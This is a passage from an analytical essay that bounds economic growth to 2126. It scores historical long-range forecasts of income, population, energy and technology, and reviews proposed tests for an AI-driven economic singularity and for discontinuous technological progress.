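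Other technologies show the same delay. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, although newer technologies spread faster. Edison's first power station opened in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and passed half only around 1919. The economic historian Paul David explained that owners kept their steam engines until they wore out, and that the large gains came only when engineers designed new factories around small motors.

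MacAskill and Moorhouse note that installed solar capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold since 1976, while the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold. Capacity grew by about 27 per cent a year for nearly half a century, doubling every three years, so an industry can grow at close to explosive rates for decades. But solar started from almost nothing, and in 2024 solar panels still supplied only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity.

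A determined government can expand production faster. American factories built about 5,900 aircraft in 1939 and 86,000 in 1943, doubling production roughly every year, as fast as Binder's automated economy. But they took workers, metal and factory space from the rest of the economy, so the whole economy grew much more slowly than aircraft production.

Most of the old reasons for delay would weaken in an automated economy. Robots would not need retraining, and a company building from scratch would not have to wait for old equipment such as steam engines to wear out. Planning permission, land ownership and public opposition would still cause delays, as would developing machines good enough to replace people.

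These delays affect the date of a boom more than its eventual size. Suppose automated industry started growing in 2090 and doubled every two years. By 2126 it would have doubled 18 times and grown about 260,000-fold, unless it hit a ceiling first. If it started in 2110 instead, it would have doubled eight times by 2126, a 256-fold increase.

### What a century allows

The ceilings imply maximum growth rates over a century. The table assumes that energy use starts at 20 TW and that energy per dollar of output keeps falling by 1.1 per cent a year, so the growth factor for output over the century can be about three times that for energy use.

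| Ceiling | Largest growth in energy use | Largest growth in output | Average growth over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C of warming from waste heat | 50-fold | 150-fold | 5.1% a year |
| Solar panels on all land | 350-fold | about 1,100-fold | 7.2% a year |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,700-fold | about 26,000-fold | 10.7% a year |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion-fold | about 58 trillion-fold | 37% a year |

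The first row does not apply to an economy that runs on sunlight collected at the ground, and nobody would cover all the land with panels. A realistic ceiling for an economy that stays on Earth is therefore probably a growth factor of several hundred. That is far above the 22-fold growth in GWP of the past century and the 19-fold growth that a steady 3 per cent a year would give. A civilization that averaged 10 per cent economic growth a year for a century without leaving Earth would need either about half of all the sunlight that reaches the planet or a much faster fall in energy per dollar than the recent 1.1 per cent a year.

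Leaving Earth removes that limit but requires construction on a scale that seems implausible. After a century of 30 per cent annual growth, even with the same fall in energy per dollar, people would need about 0.4 per cent of the Sun's output. If panels as light as Binder's film worked in space at 20 per cent efficiency, collecting that much at Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 6 × 10^20 kilograms of them, roughly two-thirds of the mass of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. No physical law forbids this, and arithmetically an industry that doubled every year could make that many panels in under 40 years, but it would have to take apart a body of about that mass for material.

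Explosive growth for a decade or so would break none of these ceilings. An industry that doubled every two years would grow 50-fold in about 11 years and reach the limit set by covering all land with solar panels in about 17. Such growth would require machines to replace nearly all labour.

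## How past long-range forecasts of magnitude fared

Many older long-range forecasts have reached their target dates and can now be checked. Capable people with good data made many of them, so the size and direction of their errors suggest what errors to expect in today's forecasts for 2126.

### How to score an old forecast

Suppose a planner in 1970 forecast that a town of 10,000 people would reach 40,000 by 2000 if it got a railway. To score the forecast, someone has to decide where the town's boundary lies, which date applies and whether the railway came. If it came and the town had 20,000 people in 2000, the forecast was twice too high, which over 30 years is an excess of 2^(1/30) − 1, or 2.3 per cent a year. Yearly figures make it possible to compare forecasts of different lengths.

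A fair scorer also compares the forecast with a naive projection, meaning a simple rule anyone could have applied at the time. If the town had been growing by 2 per cent a year, extending that rate would have given about 18,000 people, a better forecast than the planner's.

The conditions attached to a forecast cause the most argument, because a forecaster whose number was wrong can usually find a condition that wasn't met. This excuse is sometimes fair. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) point out in *What Can History Teach Us?* that a warning may have served its purpose if it proved wrong because people heeded it.

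The forecasts that people remember are also a biased sample, because people remember spectacular hits and absurd errors but forget ordinary misses. An article from Berkeley Lab, for example, recounts the inventor George Westinghouse's view that trains would probably never go faster than 30 miles an hour. The best protection against this bias is to score a complete list of forecasts drawn up before the outcome, such as every official projection of world population for the same year.

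### Keynes on income and working hours

As the Depression began, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030, which means growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He argued briefly that capital growing by 2 per cent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a century, and that technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1 per cent a year.

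In 1930, Keynes forecast that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later, and he was about right. Friedman (2015) estimates in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* that output per person in the United States was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029, and had been heading for more than nine times before the financial crisis of 2007–9. Crafts (2021) calculates in *The 15-Hour Week* that output per person in Britain, which grew more slowly than most rich countries, was already a little over five times its 1931 level in 2011. British output per person had only about tripled in the century before 1930, so extrapolating from that growth would have given too low a forecast.

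Keynes also claimed more broadly that humanity might solve its economic problem within the century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years after he wrote, and the world's population has since quadrupled. His income forecast was right anyway, which suggests that growth was more robust than he thought or that he was lucky.

Keynes also didn't define the "standard of life". Friedman shows that the choice of measure matters, because American output has gone increasingly to people with high incomes. Average output met Keynes's forecast, but median family income grew slightly too slowly. It rose by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012. At the average rate for the whole period, it would grow by a factor of just over 3.5 in a century, slightly below Keynes's range. The share of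 output that goes to replacing worn-out equipment also rose, from 10 per cent in 1929 to about 16 per cent in 2013.

Keynes's essay also predicted a fifteen-hour week, which he thought would be enough work to keep people contented. American full-time workers averaged 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930. Repeating that proportional fall would give 32 hours by 2030. The actual average fell below 39 by 1970 and then barely changed, reaching 38.5 in 2012. Compared with the 2012 average, the proportional projection was about six hours too low and Keynes's figure was more than twenty too low.

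Crafts partly defends Keynes's forecast of more leisure by counting retirement. A British man aged 20 in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more lifetime hours outside paid work than one aged 20 in 1931, mostly because he would live much longer after retiring. Crafts thinks this is more than Keynes would have expected, since experts in the 1930s did not foresee large gains in life expectancy among the old. Saving for a long retirement also helps explain why people still work far more than fifteen hours a week before they retire.

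The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* lists other commentators who expected working hours similarly short to those Keynes forecast, including the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller. Their forecasts failed too, but few people now quote them. Keynes is the one whose income forecast came true, so judging the forecasters of the 1930s by him alone can make them look more accurate than they were.

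### World population in 2000

The United Nations has projected world population regularly since the 1950s, and many of its reports included a figure for 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared these projections with the UN's 1998 estimate of the 2000 population, 6.06 billion. The 1958 projection was 6.28 billion, only 3.6 per cent too high after 42 years. The later projections were also all too high, by 1 to 7 per cent, and the 1968 one had the largest error.

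Whether demographers did better than a naive projection depends on the starting date. World population grew by about 1.8 per cent a year in the 1950s. Extending that rate from the 3.0 billion of 1960 gives 6.2 billion in 2000, as good as the official projection. Extending the peak rate of 2.1 per cent from 1968 gives 6.9 billion, which is 14 per cent too high and twice the UN's error of 7 per cent. The demographers' method was more accurate when growth was about to slow because they looked at births and deaths separately and expected birth rates to fall, though they still underestimated how fast. Keilman (1998) cites earlier research that traced the UN's overestimates for developing countries after 1960 largely to the rapid slowdown in China.

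Projections for individual countries were much less accurate than those for the world total, where errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. In projections made between 1974 and 1992, the average error for a country was 17 per cent after 30 years. After 20 years it was about 4 per cent for countries of 100 million people or more and 19 per cent for those under 1 million. Errors also partly cancelled between age groups. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN forecast 12 per cent too many children under five and 12 per cent too few people over eighty.

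Populations also change slowly, which helps forecasters over thirty years because most people alive today will still be alive then. Over a century this advantage disappears, because almost everyone alive at the end will have been born after the forecast. The good record of forecasts for 2000 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the accuracy of forecasts for 2126.

The earliest projections were instead too low. In 1951 the UN expected at most 3.6 billion people in 1980, but there were 4.4 billion, mainly because death rates in poor countries fell faster than demographers had expected. Our World in Data notes that projections from the 1950s were often out by more than 10 per cent. This can be consistent with the 3.6 per cent error for 1958, because projections improved during the decade and the later ones benefited from errors that cancelled. In 1963 the UN published high, medium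 and low variants without probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration.

### Energy use in 2000

Energy forecasts were much less accurate. According to Craig and colleagues, the last official US forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put American energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules, and the whole world now uses about 670 a year). Actual use was about 103. The forecasters assumed that use would keep growing by 3.6 per cent a year, as it had for two decades. Working back from 201 exajoules at that rate gives about 75 in 1972, so a forecast of no growth for 28 years would have been 27 per cent too low, whereas the official one was 95 per cent too high.

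Forecasts made after the embargo were also far too high, so failing to foresee it doesn't fully explain the errors. A revised version in 1975 put consumption in 2000 at 172 exajoules. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson, using a sophisticated model, forecast 168. They assumed oil would be about $25 a barrel in 2000, close to the average price that year, but still overestimated consumption by more than 60 per cent. Later researchers found that models of this kind could match actual use in 2000 only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. The models could not represent how much people would improve cars, refrigerators and factories.

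In 1963 Resources for the Future forecast American energy use for the rest of the century. Its figure for 1980 was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s, then much more slowly after the 1973 oil embargo. Its forecast for 2000, 141 exajoules, was 37 per cent too high.

Forecasts of particular energy sources were worse by another order of magnitude. Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, cites a 1974 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission that the country would have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, when it actually had 81.5. The commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, but its critics were no more accurate about the sources they favoured. Amory Lovins, an advocate of small-scale renewable energy, forecast in 1976 that such sources would supply about 32 exajoules by 2000, but they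 supplied 3.2. Craig and colleagues nevertheless identify Lovins as an exception to the general overestimate of total energy use.

Prices were no easier to predict. OPEC forecast in 2004 that crude would fall steadily to $20 a barrel by 2025. In 2025 it averaged nearly $70, or about $40 in 2004 money.

Smil concludes that energy forecasts are "not worth even the cost of the cheapest acid paper" they are printed on. *Energy Futures*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he would give up detailed point forecasts. That is reasonable for individual fuels but seems too harsh for energy totals. Even the worst forecast of totals here was off by a factor of two, which is small compared with the ranges that growth theory allows for 2126.

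Energy forecasters have sometimes been too pessimistic as well. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler points out that almost no one foresaw how far the price of solar power would fall after the late 2000s.

### The Limits to Growth

Forecasts of decline are harder to score, because few have reached the dates they cover. The best known is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome. Their computer model, World3, connects population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources through feedback loops. In the "standard run", which assumed the policies of the time would continue, growth continued into the twenty-first century, then industry, food and population all fell. Other runs assumed more resources, better technology or deliberate restraint. The team said that the curves showed tendencies, not exact predictions for any year.

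A table in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) estimated how long known reserves of each mineral would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. It gave 9 years for gold and 20 for oil, or 29 and 50 years if reserves were five times larger. Its purpose was to show that exponential growth uses up even large discoveries quickly. Many readers instead took the 9 and 20 years as predictions of when the world would run out, and critics often judge the book on these figures even though it did not forecast them.

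Later researchers compared World3's runs with data. Graham Turner reported in 2008 that the years from 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run better than the runs with better technology or restraint, and found much the same in 2014. Gaya Herrington, using newer data in 2021, found that the closest matches were the run with twice the resources and the one with better technology. Both runs imply that growth will stop within a couple of decades, though only the first ends in collapse. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues then refitted World3's parameters to recent data. Their version still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

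In these comparisons, a good fit up to 2020 can't distinguish a coming collapse from continued growth, because every run shows growth until about now, as does a naive extension of the trends of 1970. The standard run diverges from the others in the 2010s, but it has been wrong there so far. Turner noted that industrial output per person in that run falls steeply from about 2015. Actual industrial output per person dipped in the pandemic and is now higher than in 2015.

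A modeller can remove this mismatch by giving World3 more resources, but then the collapse comes at a different date, and pollution causes it instead of scarcity. Craig and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that World3 treated resources as fixed stocks, so technology could change only how fast they ran out. When other modellers allowed for invention and substitution, the model no longer tended to collapse. The data support the book's account of growth up to now, which was the easy part to forecast, but its account of what ends growth has not yet been tested.

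### Lists of inventions

A forecaster can predict total output correctly while misjudging what people will make. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included a table of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. The table is an unusually good test because they wrote it in advance and published the whole list.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated were cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. Among the worst were human hibernation, which appeared twice, and mining with nuclear explosives. Accuracy varied greatly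 by field and was highest in computers and communication, where about 80 per cent of the forecasts were right.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, compares the forecasts' accuracy with Kahn and Wiener's confidence in them. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They may not have meant that 90 of the 100 innovations would happen. But they also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 5 to 1 for and 5 to 1 against. They could therefore have given items on the second list a probability as high as 83 per cent, and should have considered those on the main list even more likely. On this reading, they were hugely overconfident.

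Muehlhauser adds that it is hard to judge how much skill the 45 per cent reflects. No one asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each item was, so there is no baseline, and many items were worded so vaguely that the panel had a lot of discretion. For example, a forecast of "new techniques for keeping physically fit" was almost certain to come true. The book's main scenarios are no easier to score, since Kahn and Wiener called them "surprise-free" and warned that it would be surprising if no surprises occurred.

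They projected that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, would rise from about $3,600 in 1965 to about $10,000 in 2000. That is growth by a factor of 2.9, while the actual factor was 2.2. They were writing near the end of a long boom, as the energy forecasters were a few years later.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts were no better than other people at making predictions in their own field. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, which matches Keynes's mistake about working hours.

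Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army's research laboratory reached a more favorable result in 2018. They assessed forecasts from the 1990s of military technology in 2020 and judged their accuracy quite high. As Albright also found, forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons. The forecasters were mostly military specialists looking 20 to 30 years ahead in their own field, where planning and buying a major weapon can take almost that long, so some of what they forecast was already budgeted.

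In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked specialists and generalists for the probability that certain countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The results, published in 2023, show that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The data are unusually clean because the forecasters stated probabilities in advance. But Tetlock's group chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the result is probably an upper limit on how well experts could forecast faster-moving subjects.

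### The dispute over futurists

Karnofsky argues that this century could be the most important in history, and people often reply that long-range forecasts always fail, so he had a stake in how past forecasts fared. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In 2022 he concluded that the record of futurists seemed "fine". He thought Asimov had done impressively, Heinlein badly and Clarke somewhere in between, and that none of them had tried especially hard to be calibrated.

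The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group of futurists later that year and was much less impressed. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. In his view, the futurists with poor records had mostly extended exponential trends and expected technology to solve every problem, while the few who did well knew a particular subject in detail. He also thought the grading of the science-fiction writers was too lenient.

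The accuracy rate of Kurzweil's predictions depends heavily on who grades them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 more essentially correct, or 86 per cent in total. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged a different list of his predictions for the same year and found a little over 40 per cent true or mostly true. The gap is too wide to be due only to the different lists. Kurzweil counted a prediction as correct if the device existed at all, while stricter graders required it to be in common use, as he had often said it would be.

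Neither side's percentage helps much with bounding growth, because a grader has to decide how hard each prediction was, and a futurist can raise the score by predicting easy things. A numerical forecast, such as 6.28 billion people in 2000, requires much less judgment to grade.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years and Morris's 5,000 points

Two well-known forecasts of extreme change run to 2100, so a quarter of their period has passed. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He reasoned that the pace of progress doubles every decade. If each decade runs at twice the pace of the one before, and the first runs at double the pace of 2000, the century adds up to

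10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

By the same calculation, the first 25 years bring 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100 years of progress. If the pace rises smoothly instead of doubling each decade in steps, the total is about 67 years by 2025 and 14,800 by 2100.

The claim includes a date but no measurable quantity, so checking it requires a proxy. US output per person rose by a little under 40 per cent between 2000 and 2025, after rising by about 70 per cent in the previous 25 years. By that measure progress slowed, whereas the claim implied it would run about three to four times faster. Output may be the wrong measure, since it reflects new inventions late and poorly.

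Kurzweil should do best on computing, where he made a specific forecast. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain, by about 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for hardware in that year works out at about 6 × 10^13, some 300 times less, though the price of computing had still fallen greatly.

Kurzweil was wrong about hardware and the general pace of progress, but his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, the technology that matters most, looks nearly right. Most experts thought 2029 was far too early when he made the forecast. Kokotajlo, Christiano and Patel now expect AI of that kind at around the same time.

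Progress in the first quarter of the century can't refute Kurzweil's total, because on his schedule that quarter holds only 0.5 per cent of it. But if the doublings began in 2025 instead of 2000, the century would contain about 3,800 years of progress, less than a fifth of the original claim. Most of the total in an extreme forecast of this type comes from the last few doublings, so even a small delay changes it several times over.

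Morris made a measurable projection in *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010). He extended the twentieth-century growth of his social development index and got scores of about 5,000 by around 2100, compared with the West's 906 in 2000. He calculated that this would mean cities of about 140 million people and energy use of about 1.3 million kilocalories per person per day, more than five times the American level in 2000. He did not expect the century to go so smoothly, and thought it would end in either a technological transformation or a collapse.

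To reach 5,000 points in 2100 at a steady growth rate, the West would need about 1,390 now. But energy use per person in the United States has fallen by about a fifth since 2000, and New York, the largest Western city in Morris's scoring, has grown only slightly. Those two traits earned 406 points in 2000 and would earn about 370 today, so the physical half of the projection is failing a quarter of the way through. The index can be on course only if war-making and information technology have together risen from 500 points to over 1,000. A rise that large is quite possible for information technology, since Morris's scores for it depend partly on judgement about how much better a smartphone is than a telephone.

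### Which way the errors ran

The table puts the forecasts with usable numbers on one scale. The last column shows how much faster than reality each forecast grew.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Outcome | Times too high | Excess growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000 (UN, 1958) | 6.28 billion | 6.06 billion | 1.04 | 0.1% |
| World population in 2000 (UN, 1968) | about 6.5 billion | 6.06 billion | 1.07 | 0.2% |
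| US output per person, 1965–2000 (Kahn and Wiener) | 2.9-fold growth | 2.2-fold growth | 1.3 | 0.8% |
| US energy use in 2000 (Resources for the Future, 1963) | 141 exajoules | 103 exajoules | 1.4 | 0.9% |
| US energy use in 2000 (official, 1972) | 201 exajoules | 103 exajoules | 2.0 | 2.4% |
| US small-scale renewable energy in 2000 (Lovins, 1976) | 32 exajoules | 3.2 exajoules | 10 | 10% |
| US nuclear capacity in 2000 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974) | 1,200 gigawatts | 81.5 gigawatts | 15 | 11% |
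| Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2 × 10^16 | about 6 × 10^13 | about 300 | 30% |

Forecasts of broad totals were the most accurate, partly because errors in their parts cancelled out. Forecasts for a single technology were the least accurate, because a new industry can grow very fast or hardly at all, and its promoters tend to write the forecasts. Income per person is near the top of the table, and Keynes's forecast would be there too, since the outcome lies within his range.

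Every forecast in the table was too high, but that reflects when people made them as much as any general optimism. Forecasters in the 1960s and early 1970s had lived through the fastest growth on record and expected it to continue. The UN's demographers in 1951 remembered slower growth, and their forecasts were much too low. Keynes avoided this mistake in 1930 by deliberately ignoring the slump. The safest rule about the direction of error is therefore that long-range forecasts lean towards the conditions of the previous twenty years. This fits Pritchett and Summers's finding that fast growth in one decade is a poor predictor of growth in the next.

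Some underestimates have been more persistent. Demographers repeatedly underestimated life expectancy, except in sub-Saharan Africa, where their 20-year projections were almost five years too high. Most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that computers and mobile phones did better than many of their makers expected. Kurzweil's overestimate of hardware progress shows that forecasts can be too high even in a field that has often exceeded expectations.

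The yearly errors can't simply be compounded to 2126, because growth rates drift up as well as down and part of the error would probably cancel. If an excess of 2.4 per cent a year did last a century, it would make a forecast almost 11 times too high. Only one of these completed or nearly completed forecasts, Keynes's, covers a full hundred years, and people still read it partly because he was right about income.

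## Testing claims of an extreme break

Keynes's income forecast took most of a century to check, which is too long to wait before deciding whether growth by 2126 will be sevenfold or a hundredfold. People can test a claim of an extreme break sooner by comparing it with what has already happened and checking what it implies for the next ten or twenty years.

An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives explosive growth this century a 30 per cent chance. People who expect it put the chance of world growth passing 5 per cent a year by 2040 at 80 per cent, and everyone else puts it at 5 per cent. Growth above 5 per cent would then be 16 times as likely if the claim is true, so seeing it should raise the reader's estimate to 87 per cent. If growth doesn't pass 5 per cent by 2040, the estimate should fall to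 8 per cent. If the claim implied nothing about growth before 2100, the estimate would still be 30 per cent in 2040, however fast the world economy had grown.

### How long a claim can avoid a test

How soon a claim can be tested depends on how fast its supporters think an economy can grow. One such claim is that GWP will be a hundred times larger in 2126. If growth stays at 3 per cent a year until the break and can never exceed 5 per cent, about the fastest the world has managed, the break has to start by 2040. With a maximum of 10 per cent it can start as late as 2101, and with a maximum of 30 per cent, as late as 2119. Someone who thinks 30 per cent growth is possible can therefore keep believing the claim through nine decades of 3 per cent growth without contradiction.

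Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in a century is hard to test early because nearly all of the progress comes late in the century. Roodman's curve gives a growth rate for every year, so he could test it against past growth.

Some recent claims can be tested much sooner. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI had already dramatically sped up research at the company Anthropic. Cotra (2026) writes that if this acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against compounding acceleration but almost no evidence against a break in 2090.

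A claim of an extreme break may be true even if it predicts no early signs, but before the break is due, only theory or past breaks can support it.

### Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of an economic singularity, which he defines as a point after which improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy and growth rises rapidly. In a typical run of his model, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. An elasticity above 1 means that information capital can replace workers fairly easily. Growth speeds up even though the pace of innovation stays constant, because a rising share of income goes to the input that improves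 fastest.

The elasticity, σ, determines whether capital's share of income rises or falls as effective capital per worker grows. In models of this kind, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Suppose capital earns 40 per cent of income and effective capital per worker doubles. If σ is 1.25, the power is 0.2 and capital's share rises to 43 per cent. If σ is 0.8, the power is −0.25 and the share falls to 36 per cent, because the scarce workers become more valuable. A forecaster can therefore learn something about σ by watching the share.

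The table lists the signs Nordhaus looked for and what he found. The last column comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 US indicators that the lab last updated on 1 July 2026.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Slowing | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Rising slowly | Still rising on its old trend |
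| Capital goods get cheaper at a quickening pace | Only slow falls outside computing | Not tracked |
| Capital grows faster than output | Capital falling relative to output | Left out, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising slowly | Rising, with computing equipment back at its share of the early 2000s |
| Wage growth speeds up | Slowing | Not tracked |

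Robin Hanson's review of Nordhaus's paper, *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, notes that four of the six predictions have the wrong sign. The other two have the right sign, but the trends are slow. At half a percentage point a year, capital's share of income would take 120 years to rise from 40 to 100 per cent. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Nordhaus's conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

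Two of the failed tests are weaker than they look, because cheaper capital goods have long accompanied ordinary growth and so are poor evidence of anything unusual. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) argues that electrification, automation, computers and the internet all made capital cheaper per unit of output without making each dollar of it more capable. The paper instead looks for gains in capability per dollar. If a dollar of new capital could do 1 per cent more each year, the growth rate would nearly double within about 13 years, the time in which the capital stock turns over. This would leave an upward bend in official US data, but 75 years of post-war figures contain none. A forecaster could therefore settle whether AI is the exception within about 13 years of its large-scale use.

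The ratio of capital to output is also a poor sign of an extreme break. Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped it because it could move either way. Some kinds of capital may pile up before automation raises output much, which would push the ratio up. But in an economy of self-copying machines, each unit of capital would eventually produce more, which would push the ratio down. Binder's calculation agrees with this eventual fall, since his fastest-growing economy needs only about half as much capital per dollar of output as today's.

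The lab also lists two of Nordhaus's indicators that it couldn't use. One is how easily capital replaces labour, which economists can't estimate reliably from year to year. The other is the growth that national accounts miss. This omission matters because a break could begin partly in goods that statisticians price badly, as Nordhaus found they had done with light.

Wage growth can be roughly estimated without a separate tracker. Wages can't grow faster than productivity for long while labour's share of income is falling, so steady productivity growth makes a break in wages unlikely too.

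### Reading the 2026 scoreboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation, though it grades two of its 12 indicators as "strong evidence" and four as "mild evidence". The other six are neutral. The two graded "strong evidence" are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock.

The lab's method explains much of this. It fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulates where the indicator might have gone if the trend had stopped in 2010. A reading above 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 per cent as strong. An indicator that simply keeps rising as it did before 2010 will therefore eventually count as strong evidence, and the lab's notes describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical trend. The lab chose this deliberately because it considers a persistent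 trend to be evidence in itself. These two readings are therefore of very little use to a forecaster asking whether something has changed.

Counting the indicators that read mild or strong doesn't help much either. If nothing had really changed, twelve independent indicators would give two or three such readings by chance, and would give six about 2 per cent of the time. But these indicators aren't independent, since several measure the same rise in spending on computing.

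The real interest rate is one of three newer indicators with a clearer logic. The lab includes it because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless they can earn a high return. In the Ramsey framework that climate economists use, the real rate rises by η points for every extra point of expected growth. With η at 1.5, a general expectation that growth would go from 2 to 10 per cent should add 12 points to real rates. In July 2026 the ten-year rate was somewhat high but still within its historical range, so bond buyers were not expecting such growth, though they may be wrong.

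The other indicators track the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain. If that share reached 100 per cent, machines would be making machines with no paid labour anywhere in the supply chain, which is what Binder's automated economy requires. For electronics the share is flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century. The capital share is the most useful of the indicators because full automation can't happen without raising it.

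All these tests check for a gradual approach to a break, but a break could arrive with less warning. Someone who thought in 2021 that AI would matter only once it could do most jobs would have expected all of Nordhaus's results.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

Another way to judge a claim of sudden change is to see how often technology has jumped before. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results of AI Impacts' search for such jumps in 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

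To measure a jump, the researchers fit a line or an exponential curve to past records and calculate how many years ahead of that curve the new record is. A 100-year jump means that an invention produced as much progress at once as the old trend would have produced in another century.

The size of a break, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on the curve fitted to that progress. Before 1945, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, pound for pound, to twice its strength. The early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump equals about 3 million years of progress on a straight line through the earlier data, or about 5,600 years on an exponential curve through the same points. Both figures are extreme, but in less extreme cases the choice of curve decides the answer. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*,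 launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size on the usual curves. But ship sizes had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for some forty years afterward.

Grace counts ten events that clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of its expected course, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor found in 1987. Another five events put a trend between 10 and 100 years ahead. A further 48 differed from the best guess by at least ten years, but in trends too noisy or short for the difference to mean much.

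About 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one of the largest jumps. The average trend had 0.001 of these jumps per year, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of one per century. These rates are too high for technology in general, because the team mostly looked at trends that people had suggested as likely to contain jumps, so Grace treats the 32 per cent as an upper bound.

Most of the jumps were also in narrow measures. Trends in features of particular products, such as the longest bridge span, averaged two large jumps each, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.3. Only three trends measured anything like overall value for money, and none of those jumped. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per pound, but Grace found no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper. The tallest Egyptian pyramids were far taller than any earlier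 structure, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Economic output combines many thousands of such trends, so it can grow smoothly even when large jumps are common in individual technologies. If a thousand trends each jumped at the rate Grace found, one of them would jump by a century's progress every year. A break in the whole economy would require either a jump in one technology that feeds into nearly everything or a great many jumps at once, and the study contains no example of either.

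"Discontinuous progress in history: an update", by Katja Grace, contains one finding that supports people who expect a break. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, for example, the 1987 record came during a run of fast discoveries. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise their estimate of the odds of faster progress afterwards, at least in that trend.

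### What 125 years without a break are worth

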